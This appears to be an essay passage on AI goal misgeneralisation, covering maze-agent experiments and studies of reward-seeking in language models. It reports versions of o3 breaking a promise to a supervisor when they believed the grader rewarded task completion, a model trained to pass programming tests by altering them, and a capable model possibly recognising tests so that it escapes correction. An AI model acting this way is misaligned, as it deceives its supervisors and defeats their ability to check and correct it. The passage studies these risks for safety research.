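Unlike biologists, AI researchers can create as many cases as they like that separate one possible goal from another. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents to fetch an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, from a small maze. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it went to first. Each agent faced 276 different pairs, 100 times each, and some pairs included colours or shapes that the agents had never seen.

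The agents' choices in these new conditions were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices they hadn't used to calculate them. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs. Most agents had kept part of the trained goal and went for objects that shared some feature with it, and shape usually mattered more than colour.

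Early training also had a lasting effect on what the agents valued. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents to fetch one object and then a different one. After the second stage, these agents still valued features of the first object, even when those features no longer earned them anything. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the new one less. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore produce an agent with quite different preferences.

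When gradient descent trains an agent on red crosses and the agent comes to value crosses, the result is a partial miss, a little like that of a parent who values family likeness. How much harm such a miss does depends on the choices the agent later faces. Suppose the developer wanted red objects. In a maze with a red cross and a black ring, the agent does exactly what the developer wants. With the same half-right preferences, it probably goes to the blue cross in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, and the developer gets nothing.

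Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history, using a model with only a few variables. If similar methods worked for large AI systems, developers could learn roughly how a system would miss the intended goal before releasing it. It is very uncertain whether they would work, since these agents only navigate mazes.

### Models that pursue the reward itself

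Researchers can use language models to test a more worrying possibility. When an automated grader scores a model's answers during training, the model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then did what it had learned the grader rewarded, the model was seeking reward.

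The team tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
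|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. After learning that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its word, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In one case with the beliefs reversed, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, reasoned that the grader only ran tests on the code, and broke its promise.

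Højmark and colleagues also found the effect outside honesty, in harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly on average. Training made much less difference when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership. This suggests that the model had come to care about the grader in particular, rather than simply getting better at following documents.

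Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by altering them. On one question of style, switching what the grader supposedly rewarded changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. The effect was smaller for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, whose behaviour changed by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original Kimi K2.5.

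The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. The results show that ordinary training for ability can make a model give more weight to its grader, but the percentages don't measure how often the released o3 would break a promise, because the run had no safety training.

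This is almost the reverse of what happened to humans. Evolution rewarded fitness and produced people who want other things, while o3's training rewarded a grader's approval and apparently produced a model that pursues approval. If we judged o3 as we judge people, by whether it pursues what its training rewarded, it would hardly have missed. It missed what its developers wanted, which was a model that keeps its promises. Natural selection has no counterpart to this failure, because nobody chose fitness as a stand-in for what they wanted. The evidence that people partly pursue fitness therefore gives no reason to expect this kind of failure to be less likely in AI.

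Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a family of fitness-seeking motives. An AI might want a high reward on its current task, want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want its developers to deploy it. Wanting to be deployed resembles wanting to leave descendants. Engineers may create this motive by accident, even though evolution rarely did in billions of years. This may be partly because a language model already knows what a grader is when reinforcement learning begins.

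### Why varied training might make this worse

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, gives a mathematical reason to expect more reward-seeking. Suppose a model can solve each kind of task either with a trick specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards. The trick improves only when the model practises that task, while the habit of thinking about the grader might improve a little with every task. If practice on each other task helps the habit 5% as much as practice on the task itself, then adding 100 other tasks makes the habit improve 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 times as fast on that task, while the trick improves no faster than before.

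In the essay's simulations, enough variety let reward-seeking win even when it started out very rare. The essay assumes that thinking about the grader gives the model an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. It also treats getting better at a task and getting better at pleasing the grader as entirely separate, which it calls unrealistic. Commenters pointed out that many useful skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks. Variety might favour these skills just as much. A reward-seeker also might not behave badly in new conditions if it reasons about what a good grader would reward there.

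Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several training set-ups and hopes such measurements will give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

If variety favours reward-seeking, as the essay suggests, Adelstein's remedy has a drawback. Moving the coin around teaches an agent not to run to the end of the level, but a model trained on thousands of varied tasks may learn to seek the grader's approval, since a grader is the one thing all the tasks have in common. Højmark and colleagues argue that new tasks would not correct a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants, because it would get full marks on all of them and leave training nothing to penalize. Developers would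 need to find cases where what the grader approves differs from what they want, and a capable model may recognize these as tests.

### How far can one case move an estimate?

Humans are a single case, and researchers already knew how it turned out when they formed their theories, so it can't count as a successful prediction for any of them. It can still refute universal claims. Most people decline easy chances to have more descendants, so a mind doesn't have to end up pursuing whatever its training selected for. But many people go to great trouble to have a genetic child, so a mind that misses that target doesn't have to miss it completely.

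The human case should change an estimate only moderately. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that training a very capable AI leads to a severe miss. They judge that the human record is three times as likely if severe misses are normal as it is if they are rare, but they think there is only an even chance that evolution resembles AI training closely enough to matter. If it doesn't, the human record is equally likely either way, so on average the factor of three shrinks to (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. The odds of a severe miss go from 1:4 to 2:4, and the estimate rises from 20% to 33%.

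Now suppose a second person looks at the same record, notices how many people still want children of their own, and judges the record only a third as likely in the world of severe misses as in the other. With the same doubt about the comparison, the factor is (1/3 + 1) ÷ 2, or two-thirds, and the estimate falls from 20% to 14%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the two people differ mostly because they use different measures of the human miss, perhaps because the first is thinking of sperm banks and the second of fertility clinics.

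Evidence from a second intelligent species that had evolved separately would help, but none is known. AI researchers can get new cases much more easily by training agents, and Brown and Young alone trained 298.
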